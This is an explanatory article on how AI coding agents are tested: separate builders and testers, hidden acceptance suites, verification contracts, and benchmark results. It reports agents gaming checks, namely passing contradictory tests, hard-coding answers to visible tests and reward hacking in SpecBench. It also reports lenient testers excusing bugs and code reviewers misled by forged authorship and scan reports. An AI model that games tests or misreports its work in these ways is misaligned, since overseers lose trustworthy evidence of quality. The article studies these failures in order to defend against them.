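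### Withholding the builder's own account

Builders usually end with a summary of what they did and how they tested it. Some of it is useful, such as the command that starts the application, but the rest is mostly an argument that the work is finished.

The text surrounding code can sway a model's security review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code but varied the supposed author (a principal security engineer or a junior developer), the wording of the task, and the verdict of an earlier analysis. All eight models changed some verdicts. The average effect was 33.2% for the wording, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Alarming text made the models more likely to flag any code, safe or not, without making them better at finding vulnerabilities.

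In a simulated attack, forged information about the author and a fabricated scan report caused models to miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected. Telling the models to ignore such context did not prevent this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises related work in which removing unverifiable comments from the code protected models better than telling them to distrust the comments. It also cites a contrary result from Thornton, who found no significant effect of misleading comments on frontier models in 100 samples. These studies all concern models that read code. A black-box tester can observe the artefact's behaviour, but a confident summary could still influence which tests it writes.

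Outside security, hiding the conversation that produced the work from the tester has a modest measured benefit. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) cites scores of 28.6% for review in a fresh session and 24.6% for review in the original session, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real.

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes an acceptance contract, a list of conditions that the result must meet. This agent receives the task and some information about the files that existed beforehand, but not the record of the builder's actions, the final answer or the delivered files, and it has no tools to look them up. The builder therefore cannot narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass". Other agents, which can inspect the builder's record and files, then check the conditions.

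Withholding the builder's account from the contract writer is of limited use if the checker later treats the builder's calculations as correct. One task asked for the fifth most similar document to a query, and the builder ranked the documents wrongly and delivered the wrong one. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as the verifier, correctly required the delivered document to be the fifth, but it checked this against the ranking in the builder's record and passed it. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did not pass the same run, but it accepted a different result whose checks relied on a database that the builder had repaired.

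Restrictions also need enforcement. In these experiments, some limits on agents were only instructions in their prompts. Asking the tester not to look at the source or the builder's notes separates it only weakly from the builder if it can still open the folder that holds them. The harness can instead copy only the permitted files into the tester's environment, along with the start-up command and any test accounts.

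### What the source reveals

Hiding the source makes some faults very hard to find. Suppose the payment service deletes its stored keys after 24 hours to save space. A retry that arrives the next day would then charge the customer again, although the requirement forbids a second charge however late the retry arrives. A black-box tester is unlikely to wait a day between two requests, but somebody reading the code would see the 24-hour limit and could write a test that moves the clock forward.

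Sun and colleagues found a real fault of this kind in a program that a benchmark had marked as correct. The task was to compute the largest eigenvalue λ of a matrix *A* and a matching eigenvector *v*, so that *Av* = λ*v* within a small tolerance. To save time, the builder added a separate path for 2×2 matrices. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), it returned the vector (*b*, λ − *a*) whenever *b* was not zero. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but the subtraction fails if λ and *a* are huge and almost equal.

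In the counterexample, *a* and *b* are about −5.4 × 10²³, *c* is −0.53 and *d* is 0.93. The true difference between λ and *a* is less than 1, but floating-point numbers of that size are about 67 million apart, so the computer stores λ and *a* as the same number. The computed difference is therefore zero, and the program returns the direction (−1, 0). The second entry of *Av* is then 0.53, while the second entry of λ*v* is 0.

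The benchmark's correctness tests used one ordinary random matrix of each size, and none was close to this case. The verifier, which had access to the delivered code, found the case after trying 4,083 arrays. A black-box tester could have found it by trying extreme values, but would not have known that 2×2 matrices took a separate code path.

Access to the source also helps a tester find security flaws. Only one input among billions may reveal a hidden administrator password through testing, but the password is plain to see in the source. Shahriar and colleagues have doubts about models as reviewers, but they mention that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, a browser whose source is public. Maintainability problems, such as duplicated logic and confusing names, are visible only in the source.

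Source access is also less risky when the code is right, though nobody knows beforehand whether it is. In the experiment by Sion and April, where every program was correct, testers that read the source caught slightly more seeded faults than testers that did not.

### Freezing black-box tests before opening the source

Sion and April's framework uses both kinds of testing in a fixed order. In the first phase, the tester receives the specification and the interface but not the code behind it. It writes tests for what must happen and for what must never happen, such as refunding a payment that the service never collected. The harness then freezes these tests. In the second phase, the tester can read the source but not change it. It may add tests but cannot alter or delete the frozen ones.

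In the second phase, the tester uses the code to find gaps in its tests. It tries values on either side of limits in the code, and exercises internal paths and error handling that the specification doesn't mention. It also receives up to six mutants that its existing tests failed to catch. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change. For example, if every test still passes after "less than" is changed to "at most" in a payment limit check, none of them tests a payment of exactly that limit.

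Sion and April ran this procedure five times on each of their services, which had 46 seeded faults in all, giving 230 chances to detect a fault. Tests from both phases caught the fault in 186 cases, first-phase tests alone in 27 and second-phase tests alone in 7. This suggests that the specification supplied most of what the tester needed for these small services. The 7 cases don't measure the value of reading source by itself, because the second phase started with the first phase's tests in view and was meant to fill their gaps.

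Starting without the code also exposed ambiguities in the specification. Sion and April deliberately left some points of one specification open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. Testers that began without the source asked about the empty key in eight of ten runs, while those that had it from the start never asked, possibly because they could find an answer in the code. Source access cannot be the whole explanation, since a tester from another provider also began without the source and never asked.

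Freezing protects the first-phase tests, but a tester that opens faulty source can still write misguided tests in the second phase. These cannot hide a failure that a frozen test has already found, but they can obstruct the repair because they start to fail once the code is corrected. A sensible rule for the second phase is to take inputs from the code and expected results from the specification. If the specification gives no answer for an input, the tester should report an open question instead of using the code's output as the expected result.

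## Writing the requirements and keeping the acceptance tests from the builder

A tester that never reads the source takes its expected results from the specification, so it has to guess wherever the specification is vague. For example, the requirement "A user can read only the documents they own" can't be run as a test because it leaves open whether seeing a title in search results counts as reading, and what should happen to a document after its owner deletes it.

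Sion and April use this requirement to illustrate a Verification Contract, a document that sets out what someone must demonstrate before the software is released. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees (claims that a test could prove false) and the evidence needed to support them. It also records questions that the specification leaves open. An agent on the testing side may draft the contract, but a person must approve it before the builder writes any code, so the builder can't fit the claims to what it has built. Anthropic's "sprint contracts", by contrast, are agreements between the builder and the tester.

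### Turning a requirement into claims that can fail

A good way to find the guarantees is to ask how a service could break the requirement. Ben could get Anna's document by opening its address, or through a list, a search, the next page of results or an export. Someone with an expired login might still get in. The contract covers these possibilities with four guarantees, and each one suggests tests.

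| Guarantee | A test that could refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets a document without logging in | Request Anna's document without logging in |
| No user's request returns another user's document by any route | As Ben, search for a phrase that occurs only in Anna's document, then export everything |
| The service rejects an expired login token | Let Anna's token expire, then use it to request her document |
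| A deleted document never comes back | As Anna, delete a document, then request it directly and in an export |

The contract requires stronger evidence than a few examples like these. The tester must check the guarantees over long generated sequences of requests, and try many random and malformed document identifiers, a technique called fuzzing. Its tests must also catch every mutant, or deliberately altered version, of the access checks. If someone removes the ownership check from the export function and all the tests still pass, the tests don't adequately cover exports. For a tool that formats text, Sion and April would accept a few examples.

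The contract also contains the open question of whether an administrator may read all documents. If so, the second guarantee is wrong as written, and a tester enforcing it would raise false alarms. Agents don't reliably notice such questions. In Sion and April's experiment, testers that started from the specification raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, but none asked about administrators.

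All four guarantees in the example describe things that must not happen, so a service that refused every request would satisfy them. The contract also needs to guarantee something the service must do, such as let owners open, find and export their own documents.

Sion and April's main argument for the contract is that a person can still read it when the code has grown too large to review, because its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not on the amount of code. They haven't tested this, since the testers in their experiment received the specification directly, without a contract. They also consider deriving the contract's claims from a specification without inventing requirements to be an unsolved problem.

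### Why the builder should not see the acceptance tests

A builder that can see the acceptance tests may make only those cases work, as with the payment service that recognised the key "retry-1". If it doesn't know the cases, its best strategy is to implement the whole specification, and the pass rate is then a reasonable guide to behaviour that the tests don't cover.

Agents that can see the tests can end up following them instead of the specification. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. They told agents to follow the specification and to stop and report any faulty tests, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of the short programming problems. The models tested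 are now old, and the rates may have changed.

Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on the contradictory tasks close to zero, because an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. But it also lowered the agents' performance on the original, solvable tasks. A builder needs some tests to work with, so a sensible pipeline gives it a visible suite and keeps a second suite hidden for acceptance.

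### The gap between visible and held-out tests

With two suites, a team can measure how far the visible results overstate the quality of the program:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

Suppose a payment service passes 49 of 50 visible tests and 60 of 80 held-out tests. The gap is 98% − 75% = 23 percentage points. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the program is correct, since a program that fails every test in both suites also has a gap of zero.

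The size of the gap depends on whether the rates count tests or whole programs. If ten programs each pass all the visible tests and 95% of the held-out tests, the gap between test pass rates is 5 points. Sion and April's evaluation gap, which counts only programs that pass an entire suite, would be 100 points, because none of the ten passes every held-out test.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in tests on 30 large tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them in ways the specification already requires. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test might need all three in one query.

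The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to widen with the size of the program. The gap that one run in ten exceeded (the 90th percentile) rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the newest models would probably do better on the same tasks, but no model in the study had a gap of zero.

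The SpecBench study calls this gap "reward hacking", but a builder that tried its best and lacked the skill to combine features would produce the same gap. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together, as in one database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible suite, the gap for one database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for a C compiler grew by 25 points.

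Some gaps arise because the visible tests leave out a whole category of cases. The researchers also evaluated a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with a well-known suite of valid C programs as the target. The compiler passed more than 97% of the held-out tests that combined features in valid programs, but it accepted many invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The document contract had the opposite omission, covering only what must not happen.

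Held-out tests can also be unfair. In a pilot on short programming tasks, the only gap Sion and April found came from held-out tests that required behaviour the specification had left open. When a held-out test fails, a team should therefore check that the specification requires the tested behaviour before blaming the builder.

### How feedback gives the held-out tests away

A held-out test loses its value as independent evidence once the builder has used its result. Suppose a program passes 28 of 40 held-out tests and the tester reports the 12 failures. If the builder patches only those 12 cases, the program passes all 40. On 40 new tests of the same requirements, it might still pass only about 28, because nothing else has improved.

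Reporting only the score also leaks information, though more slowly. Imagine 20 versions of a program that would each pass 80% of all possible tests but fail on different ones. On a suite of 50 tests, the average version passes 40, but the best of the 20 will pass about 45 by chance. A team that keeps the best version will see a pass rate of 90% for a program that is no better than the others.

Selection by visible score did much more damage in one SpecBench run. The search produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests, then discarded it for a program that stored the answers to the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. A builder can't store answers to tests it has never seen, but every counterexample it receives gives it one more case to store.

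Feedback is still useful. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on solvable tasks and from 33% to 38% on contradictory ones. So some of the extra passes were real improvements and others were shortcuts.

A pipeline can limit the leak by telling the builder less. For at most three rounds, Sion and April's tester returns the input, the observed behaviour and the violated guarantee, but not the test code. The builder can still learn the test case from the input. Luan (2026), in *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*, describes a stricter barrier at Factory, a company that sells coding agents. Factory's agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and could run the originals but not read their source.

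Before the build, the tester wrote its own test cases, including hundreds for GDAL, a toolkit for map data. It later ran them on each version of the builder's program and grouped the failures by cause. A third agent, the orchestrator, turned these groups into a list of weak areas. The builder learned, for example, that the commands for drawing contour lines needed work, but it didn't learn which inputs had failed. It had to run the original program to find the correct behaviour. The tester could add cases but couldn't weaken existing ones to suit the builder's program.

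The benchmark then graded each final program once, using tests that none of the agents had seen. With Claude Fable 5, the team scored 90% on GDAL, compared with 36% for a single agent, and the median over 24 tasks rose from 57% to 89%. The gains were smaller with two other models, and a few scores fell. Luan reports only one run per task, and the GDAL team used 14 times as much paid computing as the single agent. The results show that work guided by a hidden suite can carry over to unseen tests, but Luan did not test the same team without the barrier, so its contribution is unknown.

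Most pipelines have no original program for the builder to consult, so the builder has to work out the correct behaviour from the specification. The tester can reduce the leak further by testing the same guarantee with new inputs in every round, such as different users and documents. A team can also reserve a final suite to run only after the repairs are finished. If that suite leads to another repair, it becomes an ordinary regression suite, and the team needs a new final suite for the next decision.

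### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to companies' systems, has relied on held-out tests more heavily than most. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team, founded in July 2025, whose rules barred humans from writing or reviewing code. The team found early on that agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test.

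The team replaced many of its tests with scenarios, descriptions of a user's whole path through the software. It often stores them outside the codebase so that the agents can't rewrite them to match the code. A language model judges the results, partly because some of the software contains AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run. The team calls its measure "satisfaction", meaning the share of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

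For example, suppose each of 40 scenarios is run 25 times and the judge accepts 975 of the 1,000 runs. Satisfaction is then 97.5%. The 25 rejected runs could be spread evenly across the scenarios, but they could also all belong to one, such as removing a departing employee's access. That would be a serious security fault that occurs every time. An average is better suited to measuring convenience than to checking a guarantee like the one on document ownership, which a single violation breaks.

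The scenarios run against what StrongDM calls a Digital Twin Universe, a set of simulated copies of outside services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack, which handles messaging. With these copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting the real services' usage limits, and can safely test dangerous failures. According to Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, agents built the copies from the services' public documentation. The team aimed for full compatibility with the most popular public client libraries, the code that other programs use to call these services. This is a sensible check, but it covers only what those libraries do, so a scenario can pass in the simulation and fail in use if a copy differs from the real service elsewhere.

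Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025. StrongDM has since published its methods, the specification of its coding agent and the code of a tool for storing agents' conversations. But McCarthy's account contains no satisfaction scores, defect rates, comparison with ordinary development or figures on how often the judging model agrees with real users. McCarthy also doesn't explain how much the coding agents learn when a scenario fails, which largely determines how long the scenarios stay held out. The case shows that a company can work this way, but not how reliable the resulting software is.

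Cost is another obstacle. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model usage. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer, and he finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

### Who answers for software that nobody has read

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises two objections to StrongDM's approach. The first is that when the same kind of model writes the code and judges it, the writer and the judge may share errors. The second is that if an access system fails because of an error no human ever saw, it is unclear whether the engineers who designed the factory, the model's provider or the company that sold the product should be liable.

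A seller could truthfully tell customers that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against simulated services, and that its satisfaction score was high enough. This wouldn't help customers much, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score and auditors have no established method for checking one. Sellers also still use liability disclaimers drafted for software that people wrote and reviewed. Stanford Law School suggests a new kind of warranty, tied to satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios and the accuracy of the simulated services, but expects insurers and investors to resist it.

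The essay goes too far in claiming that nobody looked at the work. By its own description, people write the specifications and curate the scenarios, so they can answer for what the agents tested, even if they can't explain how the code works. Sion and April build on this by having a person approve the contract beforehand and later decide on the release, using a report that lists what the tests verified, found violated and left unchecked. This process records what the person knew at the time, but it doesn't settle who is liable for a failure.

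StrongDM's new owner, the security company Delinea, has since offered a technical measure. Delinea completed the purchase on 5 March 2026. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) covers the access-control product and doesn't mention the software factory. Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for "AI Software Factory" workflows and other uses of agents. It requires a named person to sign high-consequence steps, such as putting new code into production, with a physical key. The signature proves that this person approved the step, but not that they understood the code or the test results. Neither announcement addresses liability or warranties.

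Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, sets a higher bar, arguing that someone must be able to explain what changed, why it was safe and what will happen if they are wrong. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) also describes how Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran a software factory for about four months without anyone reading the code, until a major failure took painstaking manual debugging to locate. This is a single second-hand case without details of the tests, so it doesn't show whether held-out scenarios would have prevented the failure. Osmani would let agents work unattended where checks are easy to run, frequent and hard to fool, but would keep human review for areas such as logins and billing.

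Luu is more optimistic in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, arguing that agents make much more thorough testing possible for the same effort. On that basis, Luu is fairly comfortable trying to ship large amounts of code from a software factory. At Luu's workplace, an automated pipeline turns customers' support requests into proposed fixes. It has had no known false positives, but a human still reviews every fix.

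## Testing a running application through its interface

Written scenarios and contracts are useful only if a tester can carry them out on the running software. An agent can test a web application by operating a browser as a user would, and StrongDM's scenarios follow a similar idea. The agent usually controls the browser through automation software such as Playwright MCP, which gives a model tools for opening pages, clicking, typing and taking screenshots.

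### From starting the application to reporting a bug

*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) uses the example of a chat application that must let users send messages in a channel. Its test requires the message to appear and to remain after the page reloads. A complete test has six steps.

1. The harness starts the application with known accounts and data, and opens a new browser session. Otherwise a message left over from an earlier test could make this one pass.
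2. The tester logs in and finds the channel through the menus, which also shows whether a user can get there.
3. It types a message with distinctive wording and submits it.
4. It checks that the message appears once, then reloads the page, because a browser can display a message that the server never stored. It can also query the database and look for errors in the browser's log and network requests.
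5. It compares what it observed with criteria written before the test.
6. If something is wrong, it reports the starting state, its actions, the expected result and the actual result, with a screenshot. Another agent should be able to reproduce the failure from the report.

Osmani gives an example of how a browser test can provide more detail about a failure than an ordinary error message. For an online shop, a unit test might report only a timeout after 30 seconds, while a browser test can show that the "Place order" button stayed disabled because the payment form never loaded.

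The tester also has to judge when a page has finished responding. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *WebTestBench* that models easily mistook loading delays for faults. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite mistake in *GUITestScape*, where agents attributed a real defect to their own error and didn't report it. A sensible tester therefore waits, then tries to reproduce any surprising result from a clean start. If the fault appears only sometimes, the tester should report how often.

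### Anthropic's planner, builder and tester

*Harness design for long-running application development*, by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic (March 2026), describes a harness built around this kind of testing. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, but leaves out detailed technical decisions because a mistake in them would carry over into the code. The builder, which Rajasekaran calls the generator, then works through the specification in stages called sprints. The tester, or evaluator, operates the running application with Playwright and also checks the server's interface and the database.

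Before each sprint, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The tester can object that the plan is too large, the tests are too weak or edge cases are missing. The two exchange files until they agree on a sprint contract, which turns a broad aim into behaviour that the tester can check. The drawback is that the builder helps decide how its own work will be tested.

After the sprint, the tester scores the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint fails if any score falls below its threshold. If the harness used an average instead, an attractive design could make up for a broken feature.

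Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The task was to build a retro video game maker with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | The one-sentence request | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but ignored the keyboard | The player could move the character |

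The full harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, and its game still had flaws, such as a character that overlapped the platform it landed on and a wall too high to jump over. The single agent's editors looked plausible at first, but its game did not work at all.

The contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. Rajasekaran published three examples of criteria that the application failed.

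| Criterion | What the tester found |
|---|---|
| Dragging with the rectangle tool fills an area with tiles | Tiles appeared only where the drag started and ended |
| The user can select and delete the points where characters enter a level | The Delete key needed two values to be set, but a click set only one |
| A program can reorder animation frames through the server's interface | The server read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

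The last bug came from the order in which the server compared a request with its known addresses. It checked the address for a single frame, which ends in a number, before the address ending in "reorder", so it tried to convert "reorder" into a number. Prabaker and Wilson report that this bug had passed the unit tests. A unit test that calls the reordering function directly would miss it, because the call skips address matching.

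### The tester could read the code

Anthropic's tester could see the source code, so it was not a black-box tester. Its report on the Delete key named the file and line responsible and proposed a corrected condition. It also had to score code quality, which requires seeing the code. Prabaker and Wilson describe a filesystem that all the roles could inspect, and say that the tester did more than read lists of code changes.

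The harness therefore hid the builder's conversation from the tester, but not the source. The tester both used the application and read the code, so the results don't show how well a tester would do without the source. *Evaluator Agent*, a prompt for a similar harness with three agents, forbids the tester to read the source, but only through an instruction.

### Correcting a lenient tester

The tester performed poorly at first. Rajasekaran watched it find real problems, explain them away as minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtle bugs. According to Prabaker and Wilson, early versions also postponed bug fixes instead of requiring the builder to make them.

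To correct this, Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading the tester's logs, looking for judgments that a person would have made differently, and changing the prompt to address them. In a related experiment on web page design, Rajasekaran gave the tester examples with detailed scores, so that its standards matched a person's and drifted less between rounds.

The logs are necessary because the verdict alone doesn't show why the tester made a mistake. A tester that never opened a feature will report a pass, and so will one that saw a bug and excused it. The first needs instructions to explore further, and the second needs a firm rule about which faults block approval.

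A prompt can also make a tester too strict. *Evaluator Agent* tells the tester that a wrong pass wastes a whole build cycle, while a wrong fail leads to only one retry. This understates the harm a wrong fail can do, because the builder may break a correct feature while trying to fix the reported problem.

Rajasekaran argues that it is much easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. The account includes no measurements to support this, but the tuned tester did produce specific complaints that the builder could act on. It still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not explored thoroughly.

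### When a better model makes the tester unnecessary

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and ran the tester only after a complete build. The new model could build for more than two hours without losing track, and it could do some tasks alone that Opus 4.5 had needed help with. The tester had little left to find on those tasks, so it mostly added time and cost.

The rarer faults are, the more it costs to catch each one. For example, if a round of testing costs $10 and half of all builds contain a fault that the tester would catch, catching one costs $20 on average. If only one build in 50 does, the average rises to $500. That may still be worthwhile for a payment service, but probably not for a hobby game.

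The tester remained useful on harder work. In the first round of testing a program for composing and recording music, it found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, although the specification required this. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording from the microphone.

The three rounds of testing cost $10.39 out of a total of $124.70, and the two further builds that followed the tester's feedback cost another $42.77. As the tester, Claude could operate the controls but not hear the music, and no prompt could change that. Prabaker and Wilson thought the application was well developed but the music was poor.

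### How much the tester contributed

Rajasekaran's evidence is a few demonstrations, judged by the person who designed the harness. The game-maker comparison also changed several things at once: besides a tester, the full harness had a planner, a much longer specification, a guide to visual design and a far larger budget. A better experiment would give a planner and builder the same budget without a tester, repeat both versions several times, and have people judge the results without knowing which version produced them.

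Some evidence suggests that better instructions accounted for part of the improvement. In the web design experiment, the builder also received the grading criteria, and its first pages, made before the tester gave any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Rajasekaran later removed parts of the harness one at a time and still found the tester useful, but published only impressions of the results, without scores.

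Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a related arrangement in which the user writes a rubric and a separate grader, working in its own conversation, checks the agent's output against it. The grader states what needs to change, and the agent tries again. Anthropic reports that this raised the success rate by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on the most difficult tasks. The reported gains were 8.4% for Word files and 10.1% for PowerPoint files.

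According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, the 10-point gain comes from internal tests of structured file generation, not web applications. Osmani credits the gain to the separate grader, but the service also supplied a rubric and a chance to revise, either of which could have helped without a second agent. The gain is therefore evidence for the whole arrangement, and the share due to the separate grader is unknown.

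### How many bugs agents find

Research with known bugs gives a better idea of how well agents test. An early study, *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025), gave web agents test cases written by four professional testers. The agents ran more than half of them as a human tester would, but tended to misinterpret the instructions or expected results.

Kong and colleagues set a harder task, in which agents also had to devise the tests. They gave each agent 100 web applications built by an AI service, each with the request it was built from. Human annotators had already written a checklist for each application and recorded which items failed. GPT-5.1 found the most faults, but its recall (the share of real faults it found) was only 33.3%, and its precision (the share of reported faults that were real) was 25.8%.

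Opus 4.5, the model in Rajasekaran's first harness, had a recall of 16.5% and a precision of 33.0%. It used Playwright MCP, as in that harness, but without the tuned prompt or the sprint contracts. The result is consistent with Rajasekaran's remark that Claude was a poor tester before tuning.

The agents' own checklists were part of the problem, covering less than 70% of the items on the human checklists. They most often left out requirements that the request only implied, such as preventing overlapping bookings of the same meeting room. When GPT-5.1 received the human checklist, its recall rose to 63.4%. Agents also tended to pass an item if they saw no clear evidence of a fault, which resembles the leniency Rajasekaran observed.

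Newer models do much better. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) seeded 95 faults across 20 web applications. The agents could see only screenshots, had up to 300 actions per application, and received no specification. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, found 72.6% of the faults. The researchers also traced where it missed the rest.

| Stage | Faults remaining out of 95 |
|---|---|
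| The affected part of the application appeared on the screen | 90 |
| The agent triggered the fault | 79 |
| The agent recognised and reported it | 69 |

When agents missed a fault, they had usually reached the right screen. In one application, the "Create" button stopped working whenever the search box contained text, but agents never tried the button during a search. In another, a converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420, and an agent noted that the converter worked normally. Allowing longer exploration, up to 500 actions, added only 3.2 points to the best system's result.

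Only 31.2% of this system's reports matched a seeded fault, but that understates its precision because the applications also had unseeded bugs. When Wang and colleagues checked 20 of the unmatched reports, 11 described real bugs. Recall fell sharply, to 42.1%, when the same model ran in a simpler harness, even though the agent filed more reports.

The GUITAR-Bench agents had to work out what each application should do, whereas a tester with a specification is told at least part of this. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four web applications against written requirements. It turns expected results into formal conditions that software can check, and it reached 96% precision and recall. However, as Wang and colleagues point out, the benchmark contained one artificial bug for each requirement. Every bug therefore broke a requirement the tester had been given, which is often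 not true of real bugs.

Written criteria also seem to help in testing phone applications. Chen and colleagues used 508 faults from public bug reports on Android applications, and Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 57.0% of them. They also built a separate verifier to judge an application's behaviour against written criteria. Adding it to an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro raised recall from 36.4% to 61.3%. The researchers derived the criteria from the bug reports themselves, so a specification written before anyone knew about the bugs would probably help less.

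## Testing compiled code without its source

A fault in a web application often shows on the screen, but a fault in a program that computes numbers may only change the numbers it returns. If the program reports that a steel bracket bends by 0.83 mm when the true figure is 0.79 mm, nothing in the output reveals the error. Often nobody knows the right answer, because the program was written to find it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, calls this the oracle problem, meaning the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct.

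### Judging an output without a reference program

Testers have several partial solutions, which a small route planner can illustrate. Suppose two-way roads join three towns. A to B is 1 km, B to C is 10 km, and A to C is 5 km. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives an example of a fault that this planner shares. Whenever it finds another way to reach a town, it overwrites the stored distance, even if the new one is longer. For the trip from A to C, it first stores 5 km for the direct road, then finds the route through B and reports 11 km.

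| Oracle | Test of the route planner | Does it catch the 11 km answer? | A fault it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known solution | The distance from A to C is 5 km, worked out by hand | Yes | One that appears only on maps nobody has worked out |
| Property | Every step is a real road, and the lengths add up to the reported distance | No | Any detour along real roads |
| Metamorphic relation | The distance from A to C equals the distance from C to A | Yes, because the planner reports 5 km for the return trip | A road that the planner ignores in both directions |
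| Differential test | The old planner reports the same distance | Yes, if the old planner is right | A fault that both planners share |

Known solutions are usually available only for simple cases. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of 62 studies, warns that simple data may not reveal rounding errors or numbers too large for the computer to store. People also make mistakes when they derive the solutions.

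Property tests catch impossible answers, but many wrong answers still pass. For example, Osmani recommends testing that encoding a file and then decoding it returns the original, but a program that returns its input unchanged also passes this test. Agents can still write useful property tests. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an agent built on Claude Code tested Python packages this way and found a variety of bugs with few false alarms. The agent could read files, so it wasn't a black-box tester, and it decided for itself whether a failing property was a real bug.

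A metamorphic relation links the results of two or more runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct result of any of them. Chen, Cheung and Yiu wanted to get more out of tests that had passed by using each one to construct further tests. The hard part is finding relations that hold. On a map with one-way streets, for example, the shortest route from A to B may differ in length from the shortest route back, so a test that expects them to match would raise false alarms. *Testing Scientific Software* reports that metamorphic tests found faults that hand-picked values had missed in programs that solve partial differential equations, but the review found no evidence that anyone used the technique in practice at the time.

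In a differential test, a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, and some disagreements are intended. Osmani suggests removing irrelevant differences, such as extra spaces, before the comparison and keeping a list of approved changes. Rigger and Su (2022) point out in *Intramorphic Testing* that neither differential nor metamorphic testing needs access to the source, so both suit a black-box tester.

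### A builder and a tester for finite element programs

In the coder–tester experiment that Hamdi and colleagues published in November 2026, the tester checked compiled code without seeing its source. The 17 tasks cover 11 computations, ranging from dividing a circle into triangles to simulating how a three-dimensional structure vibrates. Some computations appear in several versions that supply different amounts of ready-made code. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each took both roles, and each pairing ran every task five times, producing 85 programs.

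The two agents worked in separate conversations. The tester received each candidate only as a compiled Python module. The builder received a written diagnosis and the names of the failing tests, though a descriptive name can still reveal what a test checks.

The tester kept its test suite between candidates and reran it on each one. Only the tester could release a program, and only if the suite contained at least one test and the program passed every test. The two agents shared a budget of two million tokens and two hours per run, with at most 50 candidates. The benchmark then compared the released program with a reference program that neither agent had seen.

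### What compiled Python conceals

Before Python runs a program, it translates the source into bytecode, a list of simpler instructions that it can save as a .pyc file. The translation discards comments, and an optional setting also removes docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. But Curious Efficiency's *The benefits (and limitations) of PYC-only Python distribution* (2011) explains that the variable names and the code's structure survive, so a competent programmer can still follow the program.

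Python includes a module, `dis`, for reading bytecode. Its documentation gives the example of a function that returns the length of a list. The printed instructions still contain the names `len` and `alist` and the line number in the original file. Decompilers go further and reconstruct source code. Chen, Xie and Li (2026), in *Beyond Source*, tried several on files from recent versions of Python, and at least one decompiler produced source for 204,901 of the 204,904 files. They did not verify that the reconstructed programs behaved like the originals.

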